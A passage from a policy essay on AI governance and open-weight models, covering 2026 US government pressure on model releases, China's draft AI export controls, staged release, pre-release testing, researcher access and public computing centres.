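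Howard feared a licensing board that would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world. The United States now has something similar, though no law created it. An executive order in June 2026 proposed a voluntary framework, explicitly without a licensing requirement, in which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called this a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

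For 19 days, an official order kept everyone outside Anthropic from using two of the best models available. No order could stop people from using an open model they had already downloaded. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) connects the industry's July letter to this episode and thinks the companies had good reason to worry that open models would be next. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the administration had considered acting against open models, including through sanctions on Chinese developers.

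Controlling AI through the handful of companies that make the models and chips resembles the licensing of printers more than the Catholic Index of banned books. English and French rulers found it easier to control a few printing shops than many books. Such control also gives the executive a power that could outlast the danger it was meant for, particularly if outsiders cannot read the rules.

China proposed its own controls in October. The draft would ban exports of AI that generates malware and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws, AsiaOne reports. It covers 23 technologies but exempts those already public through open-source releases, according to a separate AsiaOne article. So people could keep weights they have already downloaded, but future releases might need Beijing's permission. Since the best open models are Chinese, people elsewhere who use them to avoid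 relying on American companies depend partly on the Chinese government.

### Between publishing everything and publishing nothing

As a middle course, Howard prefers to regulate how people use AI. Besides imposing liability, he would require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and he would secure places, such as laboratories, where people could turn harmful advice into a weapon. Brooks adds that suppliers of fertiliser and synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders. These measures work even if dangerous models are already public. They do little about anonymous hackers abroad, whom no court can reach. They also don't restrain the government that enforces them, which might read everybody's messages without breaking any rule on use.

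Staged release is meant to keep most of the benefits of openness while giving defenders a head start. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on how a model performs in risk tests, and finds that developers have no common standard for deciding when to publish. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and published the weights by 4 November, but 12 days is very little time for hospitals and water companies to find and repair their weak points. A delay of several months would help them more if they used the time to make these repairs.

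Both sides of the dispute over open weights support testing. Brooks would accept a requirement for outside evaluation before release, with the results going to government institutes in the United States or Britain. Amodei also wants testing, but thinks it would have to be global, including China, to work. The two sides disagree about what should happen when the tests are inconclusive. Brooks would normally let the developer release the model, whereas Anderljung and colleagues would have the developer wait. This default is important because inconclusive results are likely to be common, and because a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken delay, can't be reversed.

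A company can also give outsiders full access to a model without making it public. Independent researchers could study the weights of a closed model on the company's premises, retrain copies of it and publish what they found. Howard regards such direct access as much more useful than a chat window. Governments could also let technical staff for the legislature and the courts see models at the same time as the executive. If only the executive gets early access, it gains another advantage over the institutions meant to check it, which matters if exclusive access could help someone stage a coup. Giving more people access raises the chance of a leak, but giving it to a few dozen vetted specialists is much less risky than letting anyone download the model.

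None of this helps the newspaper that can run only 10 copies, but public computing power would. A 2024 essay from Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that public supercomputing centres are among the few bodies able to compete with the large AI companies, and cites plans in France, Britain, the United States and the European Union. In its letter, Microsoft also asks for more computing power for startups and researchers. Konwinski wants a research commons with computers on the scale of the frontier companies' own, but accepts that even a well-funded one would not match the largest budgets. He hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards cheaper methods.

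Whoever pays for such a centre would have to give up control over who uses it. If a ministry can cut off a university that criticises the government, public computers only replace one gatekeeper with another. Konwinski would mix public money with philanthropy and company contributions, which would make it harder for any one funder to cut off access.
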